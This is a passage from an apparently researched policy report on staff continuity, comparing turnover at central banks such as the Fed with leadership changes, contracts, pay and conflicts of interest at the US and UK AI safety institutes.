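The second formula, familiar from governors' turnover rates, follows from the first because the shares of staff still there in year 0, year 1, year 2 and so on add up to 1 ÷ q. The exit rates below are illustrative and do not describe any particular institution.

| Exit rate | Left after 4 years | Left after 8 years | Average tenure |
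|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 20 years |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 10 years |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 5 years |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 3.3 years |

An organization with a 5 percent annual exit rate keeps about four-fifths of its original staff through a four-year presidency. At 30 percent, it keeps fewer than a quarter. Suppose only three employees understand a particular model, and each decides independently whether to leave. The chance that at least one of them is still there after four years is 99 percent at the lower exit rate and 56 percent at the higher one.

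Exit rates differ within an organization, and newcomers tend to leave more often than people with ten years of service. The Fed, for instance, hires young research assistants who typically stay for a few years before going to graduate school. If half the staff leave at 5 percent a year and the other half at 30 percent, the overall rate in the first year is 17.5 percent. Applying that rate to everyone would suggest that 21 percent of the original staff remain after eight years, but 36 percent would, nearly all of them from the stable half. An organization with a high average exit rate can therefore keep a lasting core of staff, and continuity depends on whether the people who leave are the ones who hold the knowledge.

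### Secure jobs and a say over policy

Pay and funding help to explain why people stay, but not why anyone would master skills that few other employers want. The political scientists Gailmard and Patty (2007) address this question in *Slackers and Zealots* with a mathematical model of a legislature and an official. The official is either a zealot, who cares about what policy achieves, or a slacker, who cares only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell which kind it has hired.

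The game has two periods. In each, the legislature decides how much freedom the official has to set policy. The official can make the effort to learn the job, and then knows how circumstances will change a policy's effects before choosing it. After the first period, the official decides whether to stay for a lower wage than outside employers offer. Even an official who wants to stay may lose the job.

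Slackers never learn the job, and they leave for better pay. Zealots learn and stay if they expect to keep the job and the legislature gives experienced officials more freedom. An invented example illustrates why both conditions are necessary. It counts the effort of learning the job as a loss of 10, the satisfaction of using the knowledge as a gain of 8 in each period, and the pay given up by staying as a loss of 3.

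- With a secure job, the official gains 8 + 8 − 3 = 13, which is more than 10, so learning is worthwhile.
- With a 30 percent chance of keeping the job, the expected gain is 8 + 0.3 × (8 − 3) = 9.5, so the official doesn't bother.
- With a secure job but no say over policy, both 8s disappear and there is nothing to set against the cost.

(The sum leaves out one part of the model, which is that zealots also care what a successor would do after they had gone.)

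In return for this expertise, the legislature must accept that zealots will use their freedom to move policy toward what they want. Gailmard and Patty conclude that it can have either experts with policy preferences or no experts. Officials act as the neutral experts of civil service tradition only if they happen to want the same thing as legislators. A legislature may sensibly prefer to do without experts where policy is simple and predictable, or where officials' views are too far from its own.

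Gailmard and Patty did not test the model on data, and it fits central bank staff imperfectly. Staff economists don't vote on interest rates, so they influence decisions only through the assumptions behind the forecast and the options they put before the committee. The model is also about skills that lose value when a person changes employer. Knowing how one institution's forecasting system behaves is such a skill, but good training in statistics is useful elsewhere, so people will acquire it whether or not their job is secure.

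### Replacing staff after an election in Brazil

The effect of losing staff on public services is hard to measure, because governments that perform badly tend both to lose elections and to run bad services. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) deals with this problem by comparing Brazilian towns where the ruling party barely lost the election for mayor with towns where it barely won. The two groups are probably much alike and differ mainly in whether a new party is in charge, so any sudden gap between them is likely to be an effect of the change of party.

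Brazilian towns run most of the country's primary schools, and mayors have considerable control over who works in them. About 60 percent of headmasters in these schools were political appointees. About two-thirds of teachers had passed an exam and held secure posts, though the town could still move them to another school. A 2018 draft paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, covering the 2008 and 2012 elections, found that a year after a new party won, the share of headmasters replaced was 28 percentage points higher than where the old party had held on, and the share of teachers replaced was 11 points higher. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. The American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022) reports the larger drop in fourth grade and the smaller in eighth. A fall of 0.08 would take a pupil from the national median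 to about the 47th percentile. That is a small change for one child, but it is about a third of what some of the most successful school reforms achieve.

The draft also rules out a local recession or crime wave as the cause, because a change of mayor's party affected neither staffing nor scores in schools that the town did not run. Towns with a new party did not spend less on education, and the result was the same whether the winner was on the left or the right. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this accounted for only part of the drop in scores. Staff in these schools also reported fewer programs for pupils, less training and less cooperation with colleagues. Some of the damage apparently came from breaking up groups of people who had worked together, so better replacements would not have prevented all of it.

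*Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores in Chile using the same method. The harm seems to depend on local circumstances, perhaps on how many jobs a new mayor can hand out. The study is good evidence that replacing staff after an election can make a service worse. It does not show that keeping them preserves a policy, because it measured how well schools taught, not whether the new mayor kept the previous mayor's promises.

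### Whether a lasting staff entrenches its own views

Long-serving staff may also preserve their own opinions, including mistaken ones. A government elected on a promise of change can reasonably ask why it should have to work through staff promoted by governors its opponents appointed.

The best-known research on central bankers' views concerns the people who vote on interest rates. *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (Adolph 2013) uses data from dozens of central banks to show that their earlier careers predict what they do in office. Boards dominated by people from private finance delivered lower inflation and, in countries with weak labor movements such as the United States and Britain, higher unemployment. Boards dominated by people from other government agencies had the opposite results.

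Adolph gives two reasons why central bankers' careers influence their policy choices. They absorb the priorities of the sector where they make their careers, and their hopes for good jobs afterward give them a reason to please future employers, whom he calls "shadow principals". *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* notes that earlier work in a sector strongly predicts where central bankers go when they leave. In *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, Adolph adds that legal independence makes this influence more important because it gives central bankers more room to act on their preferences.

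Career staff at a central bank are less exposed to the second influence if they expect to stay until they retire. They are more exposed to the first, because most of them have the same training and have spent their working lives at the same bank. The objection has other support. Forand, Ujhelyi and Ting (2022) built a model in which people choose whether to enter government service according to the policies they expect to carry out, and found that a modern civil service can become partisan in this way. At the Fed, more than 90 percent of employees' political donations in the 2024 campaign went to Democrats, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. The figure is cited in the Washington Free Beacon's *New Fed Chair Has Chance to Right-Size ‘Disaster’ of Bloated Staff*, an opinion piece hostile to the staff. It covers only employees who donated, and they can still produce honest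 forecasts.

Forecasting errors are more direct evidence of how staff affect policy. In 1996 the Federal Reserve staff's analysis implied that unemployment was low enough to push up inflation, and several committee members wanted higher interest rates. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, suspected that the official statistics were missing a rise in productivity, and he held off. Inflation stayed low. In 2021 the staff expected a jump in inflation to fade quickly. The committee and most outside forecasters agreed, but inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. At the Bank of England, a 2024 review by the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke found seriously out-of-date software and a main model with significant shortcomings. The staff had prolonged these problems by keeping the old system going with makeshift fixes.

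Defenders of a permanent staff can point out that staff advise and governors decide. Greenspan overruled the staff forecast without dismissing anyone. Gailmard and Patty's model implies that replacement staff would also have opinions, though different ones, and the Romers' findings make it doubtful that they would forecast better. Perhaps most usefully, the Fed publishes its Tealbooks after about five years, so outsiders can check whether the forecast errors lean in one direction. These arguments work well for forecast errors but are weaker on the choice of questions, since a governor cannot easily make up for an analysis that nobody on the staff thought to do.

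Warsh has tried to deal with this by bringing in outsiders. Zawya's *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* reported in July 2026 that he had named 15 people to lead five task forces on subjects including data, inflation and communications, with Fed staff assisting. Earlier reviews had relied more on internal analysis. Governor Christopher Waller told Warsh that if he knew who was on the panels, he could predict what they would say, according to Hindustan Times' *Kevin Warsh Wanted a ‘Good Family Fight’ at the Fed*. His complaint extends the entrenchment objection to outsiders, since whoever picks the reviewers can also pick the conclusions. The most important recommendations will probably still need the agreement of Warsh's colleagues.

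### The Fed's plan to cut a tenth of its staff

In May 2025 the Fed decided to give up some of this experience. In *A message from Chair Jerome Powell* (2025), Powell told employees that staffing across the system would fall by about 10 percent over "the next couple of years". The board would offer voluntary early resignation, as it had in 1997, to employees who could retire on full benefits by the end of 2027. Schroeder of Reuters noted that the memo mentioned no layoffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fed to Shrink Staff by About 10%* (2025), most of the reduction was to come from not replacing people who left. Fox Business' *Federal Reserve to cut its workforce by 10% in coming years* reported that a hiring freeze was already in force.

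The plan gives a rough idea of the Fed's exit rate. An organization that hires no one has to lose about 5 percent of its staff each year to shrink by 10 percent in two years. The managers evidently expected at least that many departures, including the early retirements. This is a minimum inferred from a plan, and the actual rate may well be higher.

Cutting staff in this way is gentle, but the organization loses a larger share of its experience than of its people. Suppose 100 economists have an average of 10 years' service, or 1,000 years in total. If the ten who retire have 25 years each, the organization loses 10 percent of its people and 25 percent of its experience. A hiring freeze causes harm later, when too few people have the five or ten years' service needed to take over from the next group of retirees.

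In November the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter to Powell from Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat. Warren cited reports that Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of bank supervision, planned to cut about 30 percent of the staff in the board's supervision division, and she saw this as part of a wider loosening of bank rules. Attrition alone could not have produced a cut three times as deep as the general one, which looks like a policy decision.

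In June 2026 the regional banks feared that a proposal to streamline the Fed's operations would reduce their autonomy, according to The Washington Post's *Waller's push to shake up Fed stirs fears over regional autonomy* (2026). The full effect on staff numbers was still unclear. That month Reuters' *Warsh pledges to follow best of Fed's traditions while looking for change* put the workforce at "more than 20,000", too rough a figure to show how far it had fallen from about 24,000. The plan to cut staff by 10 percent runs into 2027.

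### What staff can keep and what others decide

Staff are best at preserving methods and data. A new chair can ask for other measures of inflation, as Warsh has done, but the existing series, the models and the record of past errors remain available to later chairs. Even a chair determined to replace the Fed's methods needs people who understand them well enough to say what a change would do.

Relationships with outsiders are harder to preserve, because the other side can end them. For years the payroll company ADP gave Fed staff anonymized figures on private employment. It reportedly stopped in 2025, soon after Fed governor Christopher Waller mentioned the data in a speech. The economists who used the figures were still in their jobs, but no contract or law was strong enough to make the company continue.

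The staff do not choose what the central bank is trying to achieve. The Fed's policy committee set its 2 percent inflation target in January 2012 and can revise it, as the chancellor can revise the Bank of England's. Economists at both banks can analyze the effects of a higher or lower target, and their advice may influence the decision, but if the goal changes, the same staff will use the same models to pursue the new one.

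Long-serving staff at the Federal Reserve do not choose its budget, as the cuts to supervision show. Congress does not vote on the Fed's budget each year, which protects the institution's funding but leaves the governors free to decide which divisions receive it.

A central bank's leaders also decide how much it publishes. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes Warsh as reducing how often the committee votes on interest rates and revealing far less than his predecessors did. The law requires only four meetings a year, and the other four have been held by custom. Releasing the Tealbooks after five years is also the committee's own policy. A majority could lengthen the delay or end the releases, and the economists who wrote the documents would have no vote.

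## Institute directors who serve without a fixed term

The directors of the US center and the UK institute have no fixed terms and are free to leave at any time, whereas a Fed chair's term has a publicly known end date. Between February 2024 and November 2026, the US center spent more time without a permanent director than with one.

### Who appoints a director, and who can dismiss one

No statute creates the American post, so the commerce secretary fills it by announcement. Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the first such announcement, on February 7, 2024. Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly as director, responsible for managing the institute and coordinating with NIST and other agencies. She also named Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer that day, and the Commerce Department's *U.S.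 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five further appointments she made below the director, including Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, as head of AI safety. By contrast, the president does not help choose the heads of the Fed's staff divisions.

The Senate does not vote on the director, so the post can be filled in a day, but critics have no public confirmation hearing in which to examine the candidate's record.

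The commerce secretary can remove the center's director for any reason, and the president can tell the secretary to do so. A career official in the post would keep some rights to notice and perhaps to another government job, but no right to remain director. A political appointee from outside would have very few grounds for appeal. The director has neither a maximum term nor a guaranteed minimum, which Roberts calls a ceiling and a floor.

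The director of Britain's institute is a senior civil servant in the technology department. The law requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit after open competition, with exceptions for some temporary appointments, and officials run the process. A minister could not dismiss the director directly and would have to persuade the permanent secretary, the department's top official. The permanent secretary would probably find the director another job, so the director's career is much more secure than their position at the institute.

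The UK institute also has a chair, whom ministers choose from outside the civil service. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak's government picked Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce that the institute replaced that November, and he stayed on as chair. No statute sets the length of his appointment either.

### When the post is empty

American law limits how long a temporary official can fill a post that requires Senate confirmation. The limit applies one level above the center, to the director of NIST. After Trump's return, Craig Burkhardt ran NIST as acting director, and Axios (2025) calculated that he could do so for 210 days, until roughly August 2025. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act allows 90 more days for posts that are empty when a new administration takes over, which moves the limit to mid-November. An acting official may also stay while the Senate considers a nominee. Once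 the acting official's time runs out, the commerce secretary takes over any duty that the law reserves for the NIST director.

These deadlines are loose, but they give a president some reason to nominate someone. Still, NIST went without a confirmed director for about 17 months. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman, an engineer, on May 18, 2026, and he took the oath on June 30 (NIST, 2026).

There is no deadline for filling the center's directorship. A secretary can leave the post empty for years or give it to someone who already has a full-time job, without needing anyone else's consent. In the UK, the department can also appoint an interim director for any length of time.

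### From Kelly to Raman

| Head of the US center | From | Until | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 7, 2024 | February 5, 2025 | Director |
| No permanent director | February 2025 | April 2026 | Center under NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt |
| Collin Burns | April 2026 | April 2026 | Director for about four days, or never fully in post |
| Chris Fall | Late April 2026 | July 2026 | Director, later described as interim |
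| Arvind Raman | July 2026 | Still acting on November 8, 2026 | Acting director, while also running NIST |

Kelly became director 98 days after the institute was created. She oversaw its first agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that she announced her departure on LinkedIn. She left 16 days after Trump's inauguration, two days short of a year in the job, and joined Anthropic later in 2025.

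It is hard to establish who ran the institute day to day over the next 14 months. The Commerce Department seems to have announced no permanent successor. The institute formally reported to Burkhardt, whom NIST's *Our Leadership Team* listed as the agency's acting director until the Senate confirmed someone. Temporary appointments had become common at NIST, and slides it presented that June list the chief financial officer, the chief counsel and the heads of the standards office and communications laboratory as acting (NIST, 2025). The same slides covered the change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI, so Lutnick rewrote the institute's mission while it had no permanent director who could have contested the change.

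### Two accounts of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall. Journalists agree on these events but differ on whether Burns ever took office and why he lost the job.

The Washington Post reported that he had the job and that the administration asked him to resign. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's account, the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* puts his time in the post at four days, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* at less than a week. ABC News reported that the department hired and then fired a director within days.

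The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, gave a gentler account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the department chose Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources gave no reason, though she pointed out that Anthropic was then at odds with the administration. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. According to a note at the end of her article, an earlier version had said Burns would leave the center, which implies he had already joined it.

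The two accounts may describe the same few days. Someone can start work as director on Monday with his paperwork unfinished, and the department would naturally prefer to call his removal a change of plan. The Post's explanation for the removal is more specific and fits the timing of the quarrel with Anthropic, but it comes from unnamed people and the department has not publicly confirmed it.

Whichever version is right, it would have been very difficult to do the same at the Fed. A candidate's previous employer would have come up before the Senate voted, and a president who objected to it afterwards would have had to get past the rules that kept Cook in office. Burns had left the company by the time the department chose him and had hardly any time to act as director, so the objection was to where he had worked, not to anything he had done in the job.

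### Fall's three months

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. Before joining the center, he was senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, and before that he spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

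On July 20, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation. Axios' *Scoop* quoted an official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Bennet's article repeats that the appointment was "understood from the outset" to be interim, but it relies on the same department's account. In April, a department spokesman had called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. Nothing in the quoted statement indicated that the appointment was temporary.

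Some evidence supports the official's version. Fall already worked for the department, and departments often fill a sudden gap with a trusted adviser. He left three weeks after NIST got its confirmed director, which is when a stand-in might expect to hand over. But a stand-in usually stays until there is a successor, and there wasn't one. The department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that Raman was still doing both jobs.

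Interim and permanent directors of the center have the same legal position, since both serve until the secretary decides otherwise. After Fall left, the department could therefore call his appointment temporary, and no document gives an end date that would confirm or contradict this.

Fall shared control of the center while he was there. CNA, citing The Information, reports that in about April 2026, the month Burns arrived and left, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the White House was planning for three of the center's senior officials to report to them. The president can dismiss these overseers too. IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector* reports that Cairncross lost his job on November 19 and that Kirsten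 Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him. Within eight months of Lutnick's invitation, the center had lost two directors and one of its two White House managers.

### The British succession

Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had worked in the prime minister's private office, became director of Hogarth's taskforce in 2023 and led the institute from its launch. He was still director when Labour won the July 2024 election. By late 2025 he had moved to wider work on AI in the technology department, and Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director.

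On August 10, 2026, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott would lead the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This was a further promotion, since director general is one grade above director. Able civil servants get promoted by changing jobs, so the system that protected Ilott from an incoming minister also gave him a good reason to leave the institute. The move at least kept his knowledge in government, close to the prime minister.

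Jade Leung's move was similar in that respect. She had helped to set up the institute and was its chief technology officer, and from August 2025 she was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), published on September 23, announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The announcement mentioned no change of chair. As vice-chair she can still give advice and make introductions, but she no longer runs the technical work.

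By November 30, 2026, the AI Security Institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) in that capacity. De Zoete had advised Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI in 2023 and was now helping to run the institute under a Labour one. It is hard to imagine the equivalent in Washington in 2026, where a person's former employer was apparently enough to rule them out.

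Having two directors also makes it less likely that an institute will be left without one. If each had a 30 percent chance of leaving in a given year, and they decided independently, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. This calculation doesn't apply if a minister wants to remove both, because their departures would no longer be independent.

### How often the heads change

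The turnover rate for the US center covers the 2.75 years from Kelly's appointment to November 8, 2026. The rate for the UK institute covers about 3.1 years, from its launch in November 2023 to the end of November 2026. The exact dates of the British handovers are uncertain, but the rate depends only on how many there were in that period.

| | Departures counted | Years | Changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
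| US center | 3 (Kelly, Burns, Fall) | 2.75 | 1.09 |
| US center without Burns | 2 (Kelly, Fall) | 2.75 | 0.73 |
| UK institute | 2 (Ilott, Beaumont) | 3.1 | 0.65 |
| UK institute without its interim director | 1 (Ilott) | 3.1 | 0.32 |

All four figures are above 0.2 to 0.25, the range in which the average central bank governor lasts about as long as a government. The highest exceeds Argentina's 0.93 in the 1992 data. Other ways of counting would give different rates. Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. It named only Burns and Fall, so the other may be Kelly, who had left 17 months earlier, or whoever ran the center in between. If Fall was an interim director, one could also leave him out, which would lower the American rate to 0.36, close to the lower British rate.

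The American figures also make the center's leadership look more stable than it was. A turnover rate of 1.09 a year implies an average tenure of 1 ÷ 1.09 years, or about 11 months, but only if somebody always holds the post. Kelly served 12 months, Burns a few days and Fall three months, an average of five. Together they filled about 15 of the 33 months, so the center had its own director roughly 45 percent of the time. Central bank studies can mostly ignore vacancies because they are short.

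Three departures are very few to draw conclusions from. If directors normally last four years, a rate of 0.25 departures a year, and leave at random, one would expect 0.25 × 2.75 = 0.69 departures over 2.75 years. The chance of two or more is 15 percent, and the chance of three or more is 3 percent. Whether the American record looks unusual therefore depends largely on whether Burns counts, and the newspapers disagree about that. The calculation also treats the departures as unrelated, although Fall got the job only because Burns had lost it, so the 3 percent makes the record look more unusual than it is. For the UK, the chance of at least one departure is 54 percent and of two or more 18 percent, so its record does not amount to a pattern.

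The reasons for the departures are more informative than their number, but less certain. Kelly's is the only American departure within six months of a change of government, the window Cukierman and Webb used to identify political turnover. Ilott stayed through the six months after Britain's change of government. Burns and Fall left when the same president and commerce secretary had been in office for more than a year, so a rule designed to keep directors in post across elections would not have protected either unless it also restricted dismissal.

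Vuletin and Zhu's test, which looks for early replacement by a government ally, gives a different reading. Fall came directly from the deputy commerce secretary's office, so he would count as an ally. But their method defines "early" relative to a legal term, and the center's director has none. Without an end date, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a director finished the job or the government pushed them out, unless someone talks to the press. A fixed term would make an early exit visible, even if it did not prevent one.

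### Japan and Singapore

Other institutes have had more stable leadership. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body separate from the ministries. Akiko Murakami, who came from the insurer Sompo Japan, was its first executive director and still held the post in late 2025. Singapore made a research center at Nanyang Technological University its national institute in 2024, and Lam Kwok Yan, the professor who already ran the center, also led the institute.

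Neither director's stability seems to come from a fixed term. Japanese law gives the head of the agency that hosts Murakami's institute a term tied to the agency's multi-year plan, and lets the minister dismiss that person only on listed grounds. These protections don't cover Murakami, who is one level below, but they are stronger than any at NIST, whose director the president can fire at will. In Singapore the director is a university employee, so a new minister would have to go through the university or the funding to replace him.

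Going about 21 months without a departure is also weak evidence. An institute that lost a director once a year on average would still have about a one in six chance of keeping the same director for that long. Japan has also changed prime minister twice since the institute opened, but the same party led the government throughout, whereas Kelly faced a change of governing party.

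## Technical staff on short contracts and from frontier AI companies

Because directors leave every year or so, much of an institute's continuity depends on its engineers and scientists. The Fed hires young economists who may stay for decades, while institutes hire people who already know advanced AI models, often on contracts of only a few years. The institutes compete for these people with the companies whose models they test.

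### Permanent posts, fixed terms and loans

The UK institute can offer permanent civil service posts, but it did not offer them to everyone at first. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised research posts lasting 12 to 24 months and asked applicants to commit to at least a year. The notice was labelled "not fair and open", meaning that the department was using a legal exception to competitive recruitment, which let the institute hire quickly but covers only temporary appointments.

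Later jobs may have been more secure. A job site labeled the AI Security Institute's December 2025 vacancy for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* as permanent, though the label may be the site's own guess. The institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, open until September 30, 2026, gives no contract length.

The US center hires technical staff for limited periods. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) allows the agency to extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. Under the official notice, the recruit may also have to serve a one-year trial period. The job ends after that year unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest", and the agency may consider its own needs as well as the person's performance. Whoever runs the agency can therefore let a recruit on trial go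 after a year without showing that the work was poor.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The home organization usually keeps paying them, and the agency reimburses it. Georgetown University kept paying Ben Buchanan this way while he worked on AI policy in Joe Biden's White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). For-profit companies cannot lend staff under the act. CAISI also takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

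In Britain, civil servants from other departments can join the institute on loan, and staff of accredited public bodies can join on secondment. The British and American governments also agreed in 2025 to work on "exchanging talent between the Institutes", according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

### What the jobs pay

| Post | Advertised pay | Length |
|---|---|---|
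| UK institute, research scientist, August 2024 | £85,000–£135,000 | 12 to 24 months |
| UK institute, misuse red team, September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | Not stated |
| US center, Frontier Assessment team, February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Up to four years |

The two institutes pay their best-paid technical staff almost the same. The British maximum of £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, and NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, from December 2025, lists a research scientist's post at $120,579 to $195,200. The American maximum is the legal ceiling on most federal salaries, so NIST cannot simply raise it to keep someone, as the Fed's board could with its own staff.

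The UK institute supplements ordinary civil service pay with a technical allowance, which makes up £70,395 of the top salary of £145,000. It also contributes 28.97 percent of the remaining £74,605, about £21,600, to the employee's pension. Total pay for grades 4 to 6 ranged from £85,000 to £135,000 in both 2024 and 2026, because the department raised the basic salary and cut the allowance by the same amount.

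AI companies pay much more than the UK institute. The New York Times reported in May 2026, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that many of the institute's staff had turned down "multimillion-dollar" packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million a year is about ten times the institute's top technical salary. Offers of that size usually include shares, whose value may fall, and go to the most sought-after researchers. A junior engineer gives up much less by working at the institute.

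Some recruits called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. Gailmard and Patty's zealots accept lower pay in return for job security and influence, and the UK institute offers its permanent staff both. At the US center, a scientist may have influence but has little job security, especially in the first year.

### Lent by a company, or formerly employed by one

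There seems to be no public record of a frontier AI company seconding anyone to the US center or the UK institute, though a common claim is that AI safety institutes depend on such secondees. A secondee remains employed by the home organization and normally returns to it. The people from these companies whose careers are public had left their jobs there.

| Person | Earlier employer | How they joined |
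|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, UK chief scientist | Google DeepMind, and OpenAI before that | Left Google DeepMind to join |
| Jade Leung, UK chief technology officer | OpenAI, where she led the governance team | As a former employee |
| Paul Christiano, US head of AI safety | OpenAI, then a nonprofit he founded | As a former employee |
| Collin Burns, US director for a few days | OpenAI, then Anthropic | As a former employee |
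| A scholar whom the record does not name | Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit | On loan to the UK technology department |

Irving's case is the best documented because he wrote about it. In *Reflections on AISI*, he describes leaving DeepMind to accept the job in December 2023 and starting in April 2024. The scholar's loan appears in a register of interests published by DSIT, the technology department, because a relative of the scholar had to declare it. The loan had ended by then, and it may not have been to the institute.

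Four former employees and one loan are a tiny sample of an organization with more than 100 technical staff. But the institute's recruitment pages also call these colleagues "alumni" of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which supports the same conclusion because the word implies that they have left those companies.

The word "secondment" in job advertisements may have caused some of the confusion. It mostly refers to public bodies, but the 2024 notice also invited applications from foreigners who did not meet the civil service nationality rules, and suggested seconding them from "either your current employer or a third party organisation". A researcher who had resigned from a company could in principle join a third party's payroll and be recorded as a secondee, with no company to return to. The same wording would also have allowed a frontier AI company to lend someone, so this may have happened.

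The records needed to check this claim are not public. DSIT publishes registers of interests for ministers' appointees, boards and committees, but these leave out most of the technical staff. In reply to a freedom of information request, the UK government withheld the names of officials below the senior civil service. Neither institute publishes a count of its staff by type of contract. In the United States, the legal bar on loans of staff from companies makes the claim less likely, but NIST's guest researchers can stay on an outside employer's payroll.

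### What former company staff bring

People who have worked at a frontier AI company know roughly how it trains a model, when it tests for danger and which results might delay a release. This helps an institute that sees only part of the process. The New York Times reported that the UK institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading companies train their models. A former employee can still ask better questions, but confidentiality agreements limit what they may disclose, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

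Irving describes one way such experience affects policy. Within days of his arrival in April 2024, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at an international summit that May. He later worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and then advised most of the research teams.

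At DeepMind he had believed that most safety research worth doing should be done inside the companies, which have more computing power and fuller access to their own models. He later called this "a bad take". He thinks company researchers consider a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. An institute that recruits heavily from three or four companies could therefore bring in their assumptions along with their skills.

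Developers' trust in an institute is harder to measure. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the company announced the model. Former company staff may have helped to arrange this, but so may the institute's budget and its record of useful testing. Companies evidently also accept reports from people who never worked for them. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, was a leader of its red team, which attacks companies' safeguards and tells them what it found. His team broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours.

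### Conflicts of interest and the way back to industry

A researcher who tests a former employer's model may still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to return. Adolph found that central bankers' past and future employers influence their decisions. The risk of such influence is probably greater at an AI safety institute, because so few companies develop the most capable models.

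The conflict can also be expensive to remove. Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and when the New York Times interviewed him, it might soon have been worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake held since early 2023 would have grown 225-fold, before dilution from new shares. Few junior scientists could afford a similar sacrifice, and an institute that demanded it would lose some of its best applicants.

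Several people have moved in the other direction. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the US center. Irving left in 2026 to return to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit, and planned to stay on as an adviser. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the UK institute's founding members, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Colleagues and politicians may wonder whether someone who leaves for a company favored it while in office, though the move does not prove it.

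The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee formally complained of "a clear conflict of interest" after Matt Clifford took a job with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026), updated that January, also lists Clifford as vice-chair of the UK institute's external advisory board. The committee was writing about ARIA, but an adviser to the institute who worked for a company it tests would have the same conflict.

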